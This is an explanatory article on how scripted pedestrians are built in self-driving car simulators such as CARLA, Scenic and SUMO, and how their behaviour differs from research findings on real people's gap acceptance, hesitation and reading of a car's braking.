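# Scripted pedestrians in the simulation testing of self-driving cars, and how they differ from people crossing the road

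## What is a scripted pedestrian, and how does a simulated test use one?

A scripted pedestrian is a simulated person who crosses a simulated road by following a fixed script or a few simple rules. The script sets the path, the walking speed and the moment of stepping off the kerb, but does not model how people decide to cross. Developers of self-driving cars use scripted pedestrians to test driving software on a computer. The software drives a virtual car along a virtual street, a pedestrian walks out, and the developers record whether the car stopped in time and how abruptly.

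A developer could drive a car around for months without seeing how it responds when someone steps out between two parked vans, and nobody can ethically stage that with a real person. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) describes road testing for such rare encounters as costly, slow and potentially hazardous. In a simulator, a team can run the same dangerous crossing hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. These tests matter because pedestrians make up about 22% of the people killed on the world's roads, according to a 2013 World Health Organization figure cited in the paper. Pedestrians are also harder to model than cars, which mostly keep to lanes and obey traffic rules.

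*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) divides simulated testing into long drives in ordinary conditions, which need statistical analysis, and rare critical situations, which need a close look at what went wrong and why. Scripted pedestrians appear in both, as a background crowd on the long drives and as the hazard in the critical situations.

### One test run, step by step

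The experiment by Wang and colleagues is a good example because it is so simple. It uses a straight road with a zebra crossing and no traffic lights, in one of the towns included with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator widely used in research. There are no other road users. The pedestrian stands still, 4 m from the centreline of the car's lane, and the car approaches at a steady 30 km/h.

Benchmark scenes usually add something that blocks the view. In one scenario from CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios*, the catalogue behind a public ranking of driving software, a pedestrian comes out from behind a parked vehicle and moves into the lane. ScenarioRunner, the tool that runs such scenes in CARLA, also has a scene with a group of pedestrians on a crosswalk and nothing blocking the view, and its documentation describes this scene as the easier version.

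The car under test, often called the "ego vehicle" in the literature, is the simulated car whose software the test examines. Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of software. CARLA's built-in controller follows the lane and brakes when something comes within a preset distance. Autoware, a full open-source driving system, has to detect the pedestrian from simulated sensor data and plan a response. Results from one may not apply to the other, even with an identical pedestrian.

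Next comes the trigger, the condition that starts the pedestrian moving. Testers usually state it as a distance or as a time to arrival (TTA), meaning the seconds until the car reaches the crossing point at its present speed:

TTA = distance to the crossing point ÷ current speed

At 30 km/h, which is 8.33 m/s, a car 25 m away has a TTA of 3 s. Triggering the pedestrian by distance instead of TTA makes the test easier for cautious software. With a trigger at 25 m, a car doing 50 km/h gets 1.8 s of warning, while a car doing 15 km/h gets 6 s. A trigger at a TTA of 3 s gives both cars the same time, though the slower one will be only 12.5 m away when the pedestrian moves.

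During a run, the simulator advances the scene in steps of a fraction of a second. At each step, it sends new sensor data or positions to the driving software, receives steering and braking commands, and updates the scene. This is called closed-loop simulation because the car and the other road users can respond to one another during the run. The driving software can also follow simple rules. In its tutorial for crosswalks without lights, Autoware slows and stops once if a pedestrian is anywhere on the crosswalk, whatever the pedestrian's speed, and then waits a few seconds to confirm that it can proceed. If the pedestrian follows a fixed script, the car still reacts to the pedestrian, but the pedestrian doesn't react to anything after the trigger.

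Last comes the test oracle, the rule that decides whether the run passed or failed. The crudest oracle is "no collision". Wang and colleagues recorded four things:

- The collision rate is the share of runs that end with the car hitting the pedestrian.
- The gap acceptance rate is the share of runs in which the pedestrian crosses before the car reaches the conflict point, the spot where the two paths intersect. For a real person, gap acceptance is a decision to cross ahead of an approaching car.
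- Post-encroachment time (PET) is the number of seconds between one road user leaving the conflict point and the other reaching it. Small values mean a near miss, and later in the same study the team used 1.5 s as the line for a critical encounter.
- The sudden speed change rate is the share of runs in which the car brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² at least once, which passengers would find uncomfortable.

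Public benchmarks tend to roll everything into one score. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, a car's score on a route is the percentage of the route it completed, multiplied by a penalty factor:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is the weight of that type. Hitting a pedestrian has the largest weight, 1.0, compared with 0.70 for hitting another vehicle and 0.40 for running a red light. A car that hits one pedestrian on an otherwise perfect route therefore scores 50 out of 100. The formula has no term for near misses, so if the car misses the pedestrian by a tenth of a second, it scores 100.

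### A path, a speed and a trigger

The simplest controller moves the pedestrian along a fixed line at a fixed speed once the trigger fires. *Crossing person*, a ready-made scene from Foretellix, works this way. Foretellix sells test software to the car industry. The tester chooses the near or the far side of the road and a duration between 8 and 10 s. Official track tests do much the same with a dummy on a moving platform.

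The script sets the pedestrian's movement almost entirely in advance. For example, if the car is travelling at 8.33 m/s and the trigger is set to a TTA of 3 s, it fires when the car is 25 m from the conflict point. The pedestrian, who is 4 m from that point, sets off at once at 1.4 m/s and arrives after 4 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.9 s. A car that never brakes arrives after 3.0 s.

If the car and the pedestrian are treated as points, the pedestrian crosses first, with a PET of 0.14 s, but they collide once their sizes are included. The pedestrian is in the path of a 1.8 m wide car from 2.2 s to 3.5 s after the trigger, and the front bumper arrives during that time. Moving the trigger changes the outcome, as the table shows for a car of that width that is 4.5 m long and never brakes.

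| Trigger (TTA) | Car's distance at the trigger | First to the conflict point | PET, treating both as points | Outcome with real bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8.3 m | Car | 1.9 s | The car has gone by |
| 2 s | 16.7 m | Car | 0.9 s | The pedestrian walks into its side |
| 3 s | 25.0 m | Pedestrian | 0.1 s | The car hits the pedestrian |
| 4 s | 33.3 m | Pedestrian | 1.1 s | The pedestrian clears by half a second |
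| 6 s | 50.0 m | Pedestrian | 3.1 s | The pedestrian clears easily |

To miss the pedestrian in the 3 s case, the car must brake so that its bumper reaches the crossing line no earlier than 3.5 s after the trigger. Braking at 2.5 m/s², it has to start within about 1.7 s of the trigger. Braking hard, at 6 m/s², it can wait until about 2.3 s. The pedestrian will not hurry, hesitate or jump back, so the outcome depends only on the trigger and the car's braking.

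Under the counting rule above, if the car holds its speed, the scripted pedestrian counts as accepting every gap longer than 2.86 s and rejecting every shorter one. But the pedestrian makes no decision, because the tester fixed the outcome by choosing the trigger. A gap acceptance rate from such a test follows from that choice and the 2.86 s threshold, which is 4 m divided by 1.4 m/s.

Some scripts do watch the car after the trigger, though with a peculiar aim. Scenic, a programming language for describing driving scenes, includes a crossing behaviour that makes the pedestrian and the car arrive at the same moment. The pedestrian waits until the car is within a set distance, 10 m by default. From then on the code keeps resetting the walking speed:

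pedestrian's speed = pedestrian's remaining distance × car's speed ÷ car's remaining distance

That amounts to dividing the pedestrian's remaining distance by the car's TTA. For a pedestrian 4 m to the right of the path of a car doing 30 km/h, the default trigger gives a starting speed of about 3.6 m/s, a running pace. If the car brakes, the pedestrian also slows down, to a minimum of 1 m/s, so that they still arrive at the same time. Someone trying to reach the other side would do roughly the opposite. But this method is better at guaranteeing a conflict than a fixed speed, which produces one only if the tester has correctly guessed how the car will approach.

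### CARLA's AI walker

CARLA offers two ways to move a pedestrian. The tester's program can control the pedestrian directly by supplying a direction and a speed, which is how fixed paths and triggers work. Alternatively, the tester can use the AI walker, a built-in controller that follows a navigation map. According to CARLA's *Actors and blueprints*, the user starts the controller, gives it a destination and can set a maximum speed, which defaults to 1.4 m/s. When the walker arrives, it heads to another random point.

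Wang and colleagues describe this controller as following a path and simply avoiding nearby objects, with no decision-making, no prediction of the car's motion and no behavioural model of crossing. The current source code mostly matches this description, except that it includes one small decision at the kerb.

The simulator first plans the pedestrian's route, using a navigation map that divides the ground into polygons and labels each one by type. By default, pedestrians can walk on sidewalks, crosswalks and grass, according to CARLA's *Generate Pedestrian Navigation*. The routines in CARLA's *Navigation.cpp* search this map for the path to the destination with the lowest total weight, where a metre of road counts ten times as much as a metre of grass. They also randomly select which new walkers may use roads at all, using a probability set by the user. CARLA's class reference lists the default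 probability as zero.

A tester who simply fills a simulated town with AI walkers will see few of them cross the road. *ARCANE-PedSynth* (Riaz, Wielgosz and López Peña, 2026) reports a native crossing rate of only 9% and attributes it to a navigation map that treats road surfaces as obstacles.

The kerb check comes next. Where a route leaves a safe area such as the sidewalk for a crosswalk or a road, the code in CARLA's *WalkerManager.cpp* inserts an instruction to stop and check. CARLA's *WalkerEvent.cpp* contains the check itself, which runs as follows:

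1. The walker pauses, and the code looks up the nearest traffic light.
2. While that light is green or yellow for cars, the walker waits.
3. After that, the code tests for a vehicle within 6 m, in the direction of the far end of the crossing.
4. If it finds none, the walker goes. If it finds one, the walker stays and the code repeats the test at the next step.
5. After 60 s without success, the walker gives up and takes a new random route.

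The rule about cars uses only their distance and direction, not their speed. At 30 km/h a car covers 6 m in 0.72 s. A walker will step out in front of a car 7 m away at that speed, although the car must first detect the pedestrian and then needs nearly 6 m to stop, even when braking hard. The rule can also make a walker wait needlessly. A car that has stopped 5 m away to let the walker cross can still count as "near", which would keep the walker on the kerb until the car drives on or the minute runs out. In step 1, the search for the nearest traffic light has no distance limit by default, so a walker at a zebra crossing without signals may wait for a light some way down the street.

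Once on the road, a walker relies on collision avoidance. CARLA enters each car into the walkers' crowd simulation as a box with a margin of 0.8 m around it. The code moves the box as the car moves but doesn't pass on the car's velocity, so the avoidance system treats an approaching car as an obstacle that repeatedly appears in a new place. A walker that dodges only what is already close will dodge a moving car late, if at all.

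CARLA's default walking speed is 1.4 m/s in the user documentation, 1.47 m/s in the navigation code, and 1.39 m/s in *WalkerController.h*, part of a newer controller for very large maps. Walking the 4 m of the worked example takes about 0.16 s longer at 1.39 m/s than at 1.47 m/s, which is more than the 0.14 s that separated pedestrian and car. A near miss of that size therefore means little unless one knows which default was used. The walker also affects results on a larger scale, since Wang and colleagues got different gap acceptance and braking when they replaced it with a human-like model.

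### Forces and crossing rules

Another family of controllers borrows from physics. Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár introduced the social-force model in 1995, and in its basic form it treats a pedestrian as a particle with an acceleration:

dv/dt = (v₀e − v)/τ + Σ f(people) + Σ f(obstacles)

The first term is the pull towards the destination, where v is the pedestrian's current velocity, v₀ their preferred walking speed, e the direction of the destination, and τ the time they take to adjust. The other two terms add up the pushes away from other people and from walls, kerbs or vehicles. A common choice for each push is A·exp(−d/B), where d is the distance, A the strength and B the range over which the push fades.

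When the pedestrian in this model starts from rest with nobody around, it speeds up smoothly and lags a constant-speed walker by about τ. If τ is half a second, the pedestrian takes about 3.4 s to cover the 4 m in the worked example, instead of 2.9 s. An unbraked car with a TTA of 3 s would reach the conflict point after the constant-speed walker but before this pedestrian, so the order of arrival depends on a modelling detail that few testers would think to report.

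The social force model was designed to simulate movement through a crowd, and it does so believably. In its simplest version, the repulsive force depends only on distance, so a parked car and a speeding car 10 m away repel a pedestrian equally. Other versions extend the force field ahead of a moving body. But none of these versions includes a step in which a pedestrian waiting to cross a road judges a gap in traffic and commits to it, so a modeller who wants one has to add a separate rule for when to go.

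Traffic simulators work mainly with such rules. SUMO's *Pedestrians* documents the options in SUMO, an open-source simulator from the German Aerospace Center that is usually used to model traffic across whole road networks. To let pedestrians cross the road, a builder adds crossings at junctions. Each crossing gives pedestrians priority (a zebra crossing), gives them no priority, or has a traffic light. In a network with full pedestrian areas, people can cross only at these crossings, so no one crosses mid-block unless the builder adds a crossing there or leaves the road open to pedestrians as shared space.

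SUMO's default movement model divides each walkway into parallel stripes 0.65 m wide. At each simulation step, pedestrians move forward as fast as they can without bumping into anyone in the same stripe, and they change stripes to get past others. The model also slows them randomly by up to a fifth of their maximum speed. In a simpler model, pedestrians don't interact and jump across intersections. A third option connects SUMO to JuPedSim, a separate pedestrian simulator that uses social forces.

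SUMO also has a rule for jams, under which a pedestrian stuck on a crossing for 10 s starts moving again at a quarter of maximum speed, regardless of obstacles. This is a sensible way to keep a traffic-flow simulation from getting stuck, but in a test of whether a car yields, it could move a pedestrian into the car's path just to clear a jam.

### State machines

A finite-state machine makes a scripted pedestrian's behaviour more varied, but the pedestrian still follows hand-written rules. The machine has a set of states, such as "hesitating" or "crossing", and rules for moving between them. An elaborate example is ARCANE-PedSynth, which Riaz and colleagues released in May 2026. Its twelve states include looking around, checking traffic, pausing mid-road and retreating. The team built it on CARLA to generate training data for software that predicts whether a pedestrian will cross, not to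 test a car.

Each pedestrian belongs to one of five character types, which set its walking speed, hesitation time, attention level and tendency to cross. Business people make up 30% of the simulated pedestrians and walk at 1.4 to 1.8 m/s. Elderly people make up 10%, walk at 0.6 to 1.0 m/s and hesitate longest. Riaz and colleagues based these proportions and parameters partly on observational studies of real pedestrians.

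To step off the kerb, a pedestrian has to pass a test on time to collision, which here means the distance to a vehicle divided by the speed at which it is closing in:

shortest time to collision > threshold + safety margin + road width ÷ crossing speed

The threshold is between 3 and 6 s depending on the character, and the margin is between 0.5 and 1 s. This rule takes speed into account, unlike CARLA's 6 m check, and is very cautious. Someone walking at 1.2 m/s needs 5.8 s to cross a 7 m road, so the nearest car must be at least 9.3 s away at the least cautious setting and 12.8 s away at the most cautious. For a car travelling at 30 km/h, those times equal distances of 78 m and 107 m.

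Riaz and colleagues add that, in practice, a pedestrian who has passed the character check commits to entering the road once the recording car is 10 to 40 m away. At 30 km/h, the car covers those distances in 1.2 to 4.8 s. Even the fastest character, crossing a single 3.5 m lane at 2 m/s, would fail the time-to-collision test in that window. For a car at 30 km/h, the distance rule therefore seems to override the time-to-collision test, presumably because a dataset about crossing needs people who cross while the camera is close.

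After waiting between 6 and 18 s, depending on the character, the pedestrian gives up or crosses suddenly. During the crossing, the code repeatedly checks for vehicles within 3 m of a few points just ahead of the pedestrian. If it finds one, the pedestrian stops or, if still in the first 40% of the crossing, has a 15% chance of turning back instead. This pedestrian would be much harder for a car under test to predict than one on a fixed path.

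This pedestrian is still scripted, because the programmer chose its thresholds and probabilities. Drawing a threshold from a range does not model how a person judges an approaching car. The same technique can also be used to provoke failures, as in one adversarial jaywalker that runs on a multi-state rule-based controller.

### Driving tests with nobody in them

A large share of published work on testing self-driving cars involves no pedestrians. A prominent example is the self-driving car competition at ICST, an international conference on software testing. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 32,580 simulated tests in 36 suites. Three programs generated the tests by creating roads with bends of varying sharpness for a vision-based driving system to follow. The competitors had to pick out the tests that the car was likely to fail,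 and the organisers measured the diversity of each selection by the curvature of its roads.

The account of the benchmark mentions no pedestrians, and it includes obstacles, such as trees, only in the plans for later editions. The tests are still hard. On average, about 38% of the tests picked by a random selector ended in failure, compared with 80% of those picked by the best tool. Those were failures to follow the road, so a car might pass all 32,580 tests without ever having to brake for a person.

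## How do people actually decide when and how to cross?

A fixed trigger leaves out several things that people do when they cross. They slow down at the kerb to look, judge how soon the next car will arrive and watch whether it is braking, and some change their minds halfway across. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) sort the published findings into ten regularities: six about setting off, two about behaviour once on the road, and two about roads with several lanes. They drew up the list to check their own pedestrian model, but it also shows what a script would have to reproduce.

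The evidence behind the ten is uneven. Since the 1950s, researchers have measured which gaps in traffic people accept, on real streets, with video clips and in virtual reality. There is much less research on what people do after they step off the kerb.

### How long a gap is enough

The longer a car's time to arrival, the more people cross in front of it. Petzoldt (2014), in *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates*, describes two early street studies. In 1953 R. L. Moore watched people at a crossing with a central island. When a vehicle was about 18 m away, around 75% crossed in front of it if it was doing 5 to 10 mph, but only 25% if it was doing 20 to 25 mph. The slow vehicles were 4 to 8 s away and the fast ones about 2 s or less, so people can't have been judging by distance alone. Two years later Cohen, Dearnaley and Hansel found that about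 half of pedestrians accepted a gap of 4 to 5 s, and almost nobody accepted 2.5 s or less.

*Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions* (2019) cites a longer, more recent field figure from Brewer and colleagues, who put "85% gap acceptances" between 5.3 and 9.4 s. The phrase could mean that most accepted gaps fell in that range, or that the 85th percentile did at the various sites. Either way, the figure depends on the traffic as well as the people. Someone on a quiet street may accept a 9 s gap only because the next car happens to be 9 s away.

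Laboratory studies look instead for the gap that a person would accept half the time. The experimenter shows each participant many gaps and fits a logistic curve to the yes and no answers:

p(cross) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(x − α)/β))

Here x is the gap, α is the gap with a 50% chance of acceptance, and β sets how gradually the chance of acceptance rises as the gap grows. The constant-speed pedestrian in the earlier worked example would have an α of 2.86 s and a β of zero. Real people differ in α, and the same person will sometimes accept a gap and later refuse one of the same size.

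*To cross or not to cross?* (Theofilatos, Ziakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) pooled results from 14 publications on people crossing between junctions. Each extra second of gap in traffic multiplied the odds of crossing by 7.22. At that rate, a person with a 20% chance of taking a 3 s gap would have a 64% chance of taking a 4 s gap.

### Faster cars, shorter gaps

Petzoldt found that students accepted shorter time gaps in front of a faster car, even though it would hurt them more. He showed 53 students short driving-simulator clips of a car approaching at 30 or 50 km/h. The screen went blank when the car was between 1 and 5 s away, and the students pressed a key to say whether they would have crossed. Among the 48 whose answers he could use, the average accepted gap was 3.57 s at 30 km/h and 2.98 s at 50 km/h.

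Pressing a key is not crossing a road, and Petzoldt himself warns that people tend to be more cautious when they have to walk. Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining unsafe pedestrian road crossing behaviours using a Psychophysics-based gap acceptance model*, analysed an experiment in which they did walk. Sixty people aged 19 to 34 stood in a room-sized simulator with the street projected around them, and crossed a 3.5 m lane between two cars if they felt comfortable and safe doing so. The 4,270 valid trials gave these rates of crossing:

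| Gap between the cars | 25 mph (40 km/h) | 30 mph (48 km/h) | 35 mph (56 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4.2% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 3 s | 23.6% | 26.1% | 27.7% |
| 4 s | 44.7% | 48.3% | 58.8% |
| 5 s | 69.4% | 75.4% | 82.9% |

Acceptance rises with speed in every row except the 2 s gap, which hardly anyone took. Participants walked faster in shorter gaps but not in front of faster cars, so their safety margin shrank. Of those who took a 3 s gap, about 80% at 25 mph and 91% at 35 mph had not reached the far pavement when the second car got to the crossing point. The car would not necessarily have hit them all, since it drove down the middle of the lane and a pedestrian could be clear of it while still in the road.

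Not every study finds that young adults accept shorter time gaps in front of faster cars. In *Age-related differences in street-crossing decisions*, Lobjois and Cavallo (2007) ran two experiments in which people judged gaps without walking. Under time pressure, every age group accepted shorter time gaps when cars were faster. Without time pressure, only older people did, and young people accepted the same time gap at any speed.

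In *Elderly Pedestrians’ Visual Timing Strategies in a Simulated Street-Crossing Situation*, Cavallo, Lobjois and colleagues had 78 people walk across a simulated street 4.2 m wide. The typical accepted gap fell from 3.74 s at 40 km/h to 3.18 s at 60 km/h, but the fall was statistically significant only in the two groups aged over 60. Even so, the youngest group's safety margin was significantly smaller at the higher speed. The experiment that Tian and colleagues analysed was better able to detect a small effect in young people, because all sixty of its participants were young and each did 72 trials, compared with 30 in this one. The effect of vehicle speed on accepted gaps therefore looks solid in older people, and smaller or more dependent on circumstances in young ones.

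The meta-analysis conflicts more sharply because it found an effect in the opposite direction, with each unit of extra vehicle speed cutting the odds of crossing by 10%. The most likely reason is that the studies held different things constant. At a given distance, a faster car leaves less time to cross, so fewer people do, as Moore saw. If TTA is held constant instead, the faster car is farther away and more people cross. On a real street, speed, distance and time all vary together, so the direction of the speed effect depends on which of the other two the statistical model takes into account.

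### Why a faster car can look less urgent

An approaching car takes up more and more of a pedestrian's field of view. Psychologists call this expansion looming, and measure it as the rate at which the car's visual angle grows. Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, give the rate for a car of width w at distance Z, coming straight on at speed v:

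looming = w × v ÷ (Z² + w²/4)

Unless the car is very close, the w²/4 is too small to matter. Since Z equals v × TTA, the formula then reduces to:

looming ≈ w ÷ (v × TTA²)

Speed is now in the denominator. For a car 1.8 m wide with a TTA of 4 s, looming is about 0.0135 rad/s at 30 km/h and 0.0081 rad/s at 50 km/h. The faster car is farther away, so its image grows more slowly and it looks less urgent, although it will arrive at the same moment. If both cars are 40 m away, the faster car looms more quickly, at 0.0156 rad/s for 50 km/h compared with 0.0094 rad/s for 30 km/h. Looming alone can therefore produce both of the speed effects that seemed to conflict.

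The formula can also be checked against older data. If people cross whenever looming is below some personal limit, the time gap they accept should be inversely proportional to the square root of the car's speed. Petzoldt measured an accepted gap of 3.57 s at 30 km/h, so the gap at 50 km/h should be 2.77 s. A pedestrian who went by distance alone would accept 2.14 s, and one who judged time correctly would still want 3.57 s. The students accepted 2.98 s. For the walking experiment by Cavallo and colleagues, the same calculation gives 3.05 s for looming and 2.49 s for distance, and the measured gap was 3.18 s. The looming prediction is closest in both cases, though it somewhat overstates the effect of speed.

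In the two-car experiment, Tian and colleagues found that the results for all twelve combinations of gap and speed fell close to a single curve when plotted against looming. The 50% point on their fitted line is about 0.011 rad/s, using a fuller formula for looming that also counts the visible side of the car. A model with looming as its only cue fitted the decisions better than one with speed and time gap, and had one fewer parameter.

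Petzoldt instead suggests that people try to judge the time and get it wrong. His students also watched the same clips and pressed a key when they thought the car would have arrived. They gave longer estimates for the faster car. When he replaced the true gap with each student's own estimate, the speed effect disappeared, with accepted gaps of 3.80 s at 30 km/h and 3.70 s at 50 km/h. In a second experiment, with film of a real car and two age groups, the effect shrank to less than a sixth of its size.

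Against this, Tian and colleagues cite work by Beggiato and colleagues in which speed affected time estimates and crossing decisions differently, which is hard to explain if people base their decisions on those estimates. Both accounts could be partly right, since looming may be what distorts the estimates. It is still unclear whether people estimate a time at all before they cross.

### Hesitation and impatience

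Before crossing, people often slow down, pause or stop while they assess the traffic. Wang, Ebel and colleagues list this hesitation among the regularities in pedestrian behaviour, and cite evidence that it becomes more common as traffic gets denser.

The evidence that people grow impatient and take gaps they had earlier refused is poor, though many accounts of crossing say they do. In the meta-analysis by Theofilatos and colleagues, waiting time had no significant effect on the odds of crossing, but each attempt to cross multiplied the odds by 16.6. Wang, Ebel and colleagues cite this meta-analysis in support of impatience, but only the result on attempts fits, and that may be because people who are keen to get across make more attempts.

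The continuous-traffic study by Tian and colleagues suggests the opposite. Sixty people completed a total of 1,920 trials, crossing a single simulated lane in a stream of vehicles moving at 30 mph. One sequence opened with three gaps of 1 s, which hardly anyone was expected to take, followed by three gaps of 3 s. Acceptance of the 3 s gaps fell from 27.9% for the first to 10.5% for the second and 8.1% for the third. To explain the fall, the researchers propose that people are reluctant to accept a gap that looks no better than one they have already refused, and that they hold back if the next gap looks at least as good as the present one.

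Part of the fall must be due to selection, because people willing to cross in a 3 s gap had already left the kerb before the second such gap came, and the more cautious people remained. The sequence up to the end of the third 3 s gap lasted only 12 s, which is hardly long enough to make anyone impatient. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that someone who has waited in the rain for two minutes will take a risk, but it is evidence against simulating pedestrians whose required gap shrinks steadily from the first second of waiting.

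### Reading the car's braking

Once a car brakes, the time to arrival (TTA) calculated from its current speed no longer predicts when it will arrive, and pedestrians have to work out whether it is stopping for them. In *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’ crossing decisions*, Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023) put 30 people in a simulator, where a car with nobody at the wheel approached them. The car started at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, either 3 or 6 s away. It held its speed, braked from the start, or held its speed for a while and then braked harder. When it braked, it always stopped 2.5 m short of the participant. For a car that started at 40 km/h and 6 s away, the deceleration was just under 1 m/s² with early braking and 2.3 m/s² with late braking.

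Over 1,080 trials, people started crossing sooner when the car began braking early. In a separate task, they watched parts of the same approaches and judged whether the car was stopping or passing. They were more accurate when it braked early. They also tended to assume that a slow car was yielding, whether or not it was, which could be dangerous if the car was only driving slowly.

When the gap was long, speed had opposite effects on the two kinds of answer. The researchers take this to mean that people with plenty of time may cross without relying on a judgment about whether the car will stop.

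The image of the car contains enough information for that judgment. The car's visual angle divided by its looming rate is called tau, and it roughly equals the car's distance divided by its speed. Tau falls by one second every second if the car keeps a constant speed. If the car brakes at a constant rate a and will stop exactly at the observer, its distance at speed v is v²/2a, so tau is v/2a and falls by half a second every second. If tau falls more slowly than that, the current braking is enough to stop the car in time.

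Lee et al. (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're stopping for?*, likewise found that 30 people wearing virtual-reality headsets could tell from a car's motion that it was slowing down, and crossed more often when it was yielding to them. Where the car stops also seems to matter. Wang, Ebel and colleagues show data from an earlier experiment in which human participants set off sooner for a car that stopped 8 m away than for one that stopped 4 m away. The car that stopped 8 m away also began braking earlier, so the comparison can't separate the effect of stopping distance from that of earlier braking.

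### After stepping off the kerb

Some people start to cross, decide that the gap is too short and return to the kerb. Others speed up or step back out of a car's way. Wang, Ebel and colleagues treat these as two regularities, but cite narrower evidence for them than for gap choice. They rely on a study of countdown timers in the United Arab Emirates for turning back, and on observations at an unmarked road in China for running and stepping back.

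In a field study of 254 people crossing an unmarked road in China, 31.9% ran and 11.4% stepped back when they met vehicles. About two-thirds did not look for vehicles after arriving at the kerb. These proportions probably reflect that road as much as pedestrians in general, but they show that evasive movement can be ordinary behaviour, at least where drivers don't expect to stop.

Laboratory experiments add little on this point. Participants in the two-car experiment needed only about 3 s to cross the lane, so they had hardly any time to change their minds, and most of the experiments ended each trial by recording only whether and when the person went.

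On a wider road, people also choose between waiting until every lane is clear to cross in one go and taking the lanes one at a time, pausing between them, which researchers call rolling crossing. Wang, Ebel and colleagues, citing observations at Chinese crosswalks between junctions, say that people cross in one go when traffic is light and use rolling crossing when it is dense.

People may use rolling crossing to avoid waiting for a gap in every lane at once. Suppose that each lane offers a suitable gap a third of the time, independently of the others. Two lanes would be open together only a ninth of the time, and four lanes about 1% of the time, so a person who insisted on crossing in one go could wait a very long time. Rolling crossing gets them over sooner, but leaves them standing between lanes of moving cars.

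### Age, company and country

In Petzoldt's second experiment, older people were more cautious than younger people in front of slow cars, but not in front of fast ones. The experiment compared people aged 20 to 45 with people aged 65 to 80, with 22 in each group before exclusions. At 30 km/h, the older group wanted a gap about 1.6 s longer than the younger one did. At 50 km/h, the two groups accepted practically the same gap.

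Older people need more time to cross. In Cavallo and colleagues' walking experiment, people in their twenties took 4.06 s on average to cross the street and people in their seventies took 4.56 s. For all age groups together, the share of accepted crossings that left a margin under 1.5 s rose from 29.9% when cars approached at 40 km/h to 51.1% at 60 km/h, but only the older groups showed this rise. Cavallo and colleagues think that older people rely on distance because they have trouble seeing slow visual motion. Petzoldt attributes the pattern to misjudged arrival times. Under either explanation, a simulated elderly pedestrian who differs from a young one only in walking speed does not reproduce the increase in narrow margins at higher car speeds.

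People also take cues from those around them. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual-reality experiment in CARLA with 15 people in Alcalá de Henares, Spain, and 15 in Sydney. Each participant stood at a crosswalk with a group of virtual pedestrians as a self-driving car approached. The group either waited until the car had stopped, started crossing when it had nearly finished braking, or walked out before it began to brake.

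Spanish participants tended to enter the lane earlier when the group was daring, even in front of a car that failed to yield. The Australians followed a daring group only when the car was braking gently. In most conditions, the Spanish participants entered the lane while the car was farther away than it was when the Australians entered. The researchers interpret this as greater daring, because it was then less clear that the car would stop. The experiment can't establish much about Spaniards and Australians, because it had 15 people per city and used a different headset model in each. The evidence for the group's influence is stronger, because each participant experienced every version.

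Martín Serrano and colleagues also cite a comparison of people crossing at red lights in France and Japan, in which Japanese pedestrians were half as likely as French ones to be influenced by what others did. The rates of the other behaviours described here may also differ between countries, since the main gap experiments come from Britain, France and Germany, and the observations of rolling crossing and evasive running come from China.

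### In front of driverless cars

Most of these findings concern cars with drivers, or cars whose driver the participants had no reason to think about. To see whether an empty driving seat changes how pedestrians behave, researchers have used ordinary cars made to look driverless. *Pedestrians’ road crossing behaviour in front of automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Homem de Almeida Correia and Hagenzieker, 2020) summarises two such field studies.

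In a study by Rothenbücher and colleagues, 67 pedestrians met a car that seemed to have no driver. They believed it was driving itself and reacted much as they would to any other car. Some hesitated, but only when the car behaved oddly. In another study, by Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues, 24 people met a car with a fake driver, who was sometimes inattentive. The car sometimes had a sign saying it was automated. The gaps people would accept did not change measurably, although some of those who noticed the sign said they felt less sure about crossing.

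Razmi Rad and colleagues got a different result in a computer experiment in which sixty people steered an avatar across a road to catch a train. Their decisions were affected by whether the approaching car was automated, their age, how familiar they were with automated cars, and whether the car used lights to signal what it was about to do. But an experiment in which some cars are visibly automated and others are not draws attention to the difference, and controlling an avatar carries no risk, so the field studies are probably the better guide to a first encounter on a street.

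Studies in which people meet a fake driverless car once are a poor guide to how they would behave after many encounters, because one meeting gives them no chance to learn that the car always stops. The economist Adam Millard-Ball has argued from game theory that pedestrians will learn to exploit driverless cars, because stepping out in front of a car that always stops carries almost no risk. In a questionnaire by Deb and colleagues, people with riskier habits in traffic gave answers that fit this, indicating that they would cross with less attention in front of a fully automated car. The behaviour is plausible, but a theory and a questionnaire can't tell us how many people actually step out to test a car, so these studies give testers no rate to use in a simulation.

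### What the simplest scripts leave out

Wang, Ebel and colleagues say that CARLA's AI walker reproduces three of their ten regularities: hesitating, abandoning a crossing and crossing in one go. Its source code supports hesitating and crossing in one go. The kerb check has no rule for turning back, so any retreat on the road would have to come from collision avoidance. The walker's 6 m rule also happens to reproduce two other regularities, but at distances where a sensible person would already have decided. The table lists the ten in order and adds age and being with other people.

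| What people do | Fixed-path script | AI walker |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitate at the kerb | Only if the tester scripts a pause | Yes, it stops to check |
| Take shorter gaps after a long wait (disputed) | No | No, it gives up after 60 s |
| Cross more often at longer TTA | Only as a single fixed threshold | Only around 0.7 s at 30 km/h |
| Accept faster cars more often at equal TTA | No | Only at TTAs under a second |
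| Set off sooner when a yielding car approaches slowly | No | No |
| Set off sooner when a car stops farther back | No | No, but a car stopped within 6 m can hold it at the kerb |
| Turn back after starting | No | Credited by Wang, Ebel and colleagues, with no explicit rule |
| Run or step back from danger | No | No |
| Cross in one go in light traffic | Yes, in any traffic | Yes, in any traffic |
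| Cross lane by lane in dense traffic | Only if the tester scripts the stops | No |
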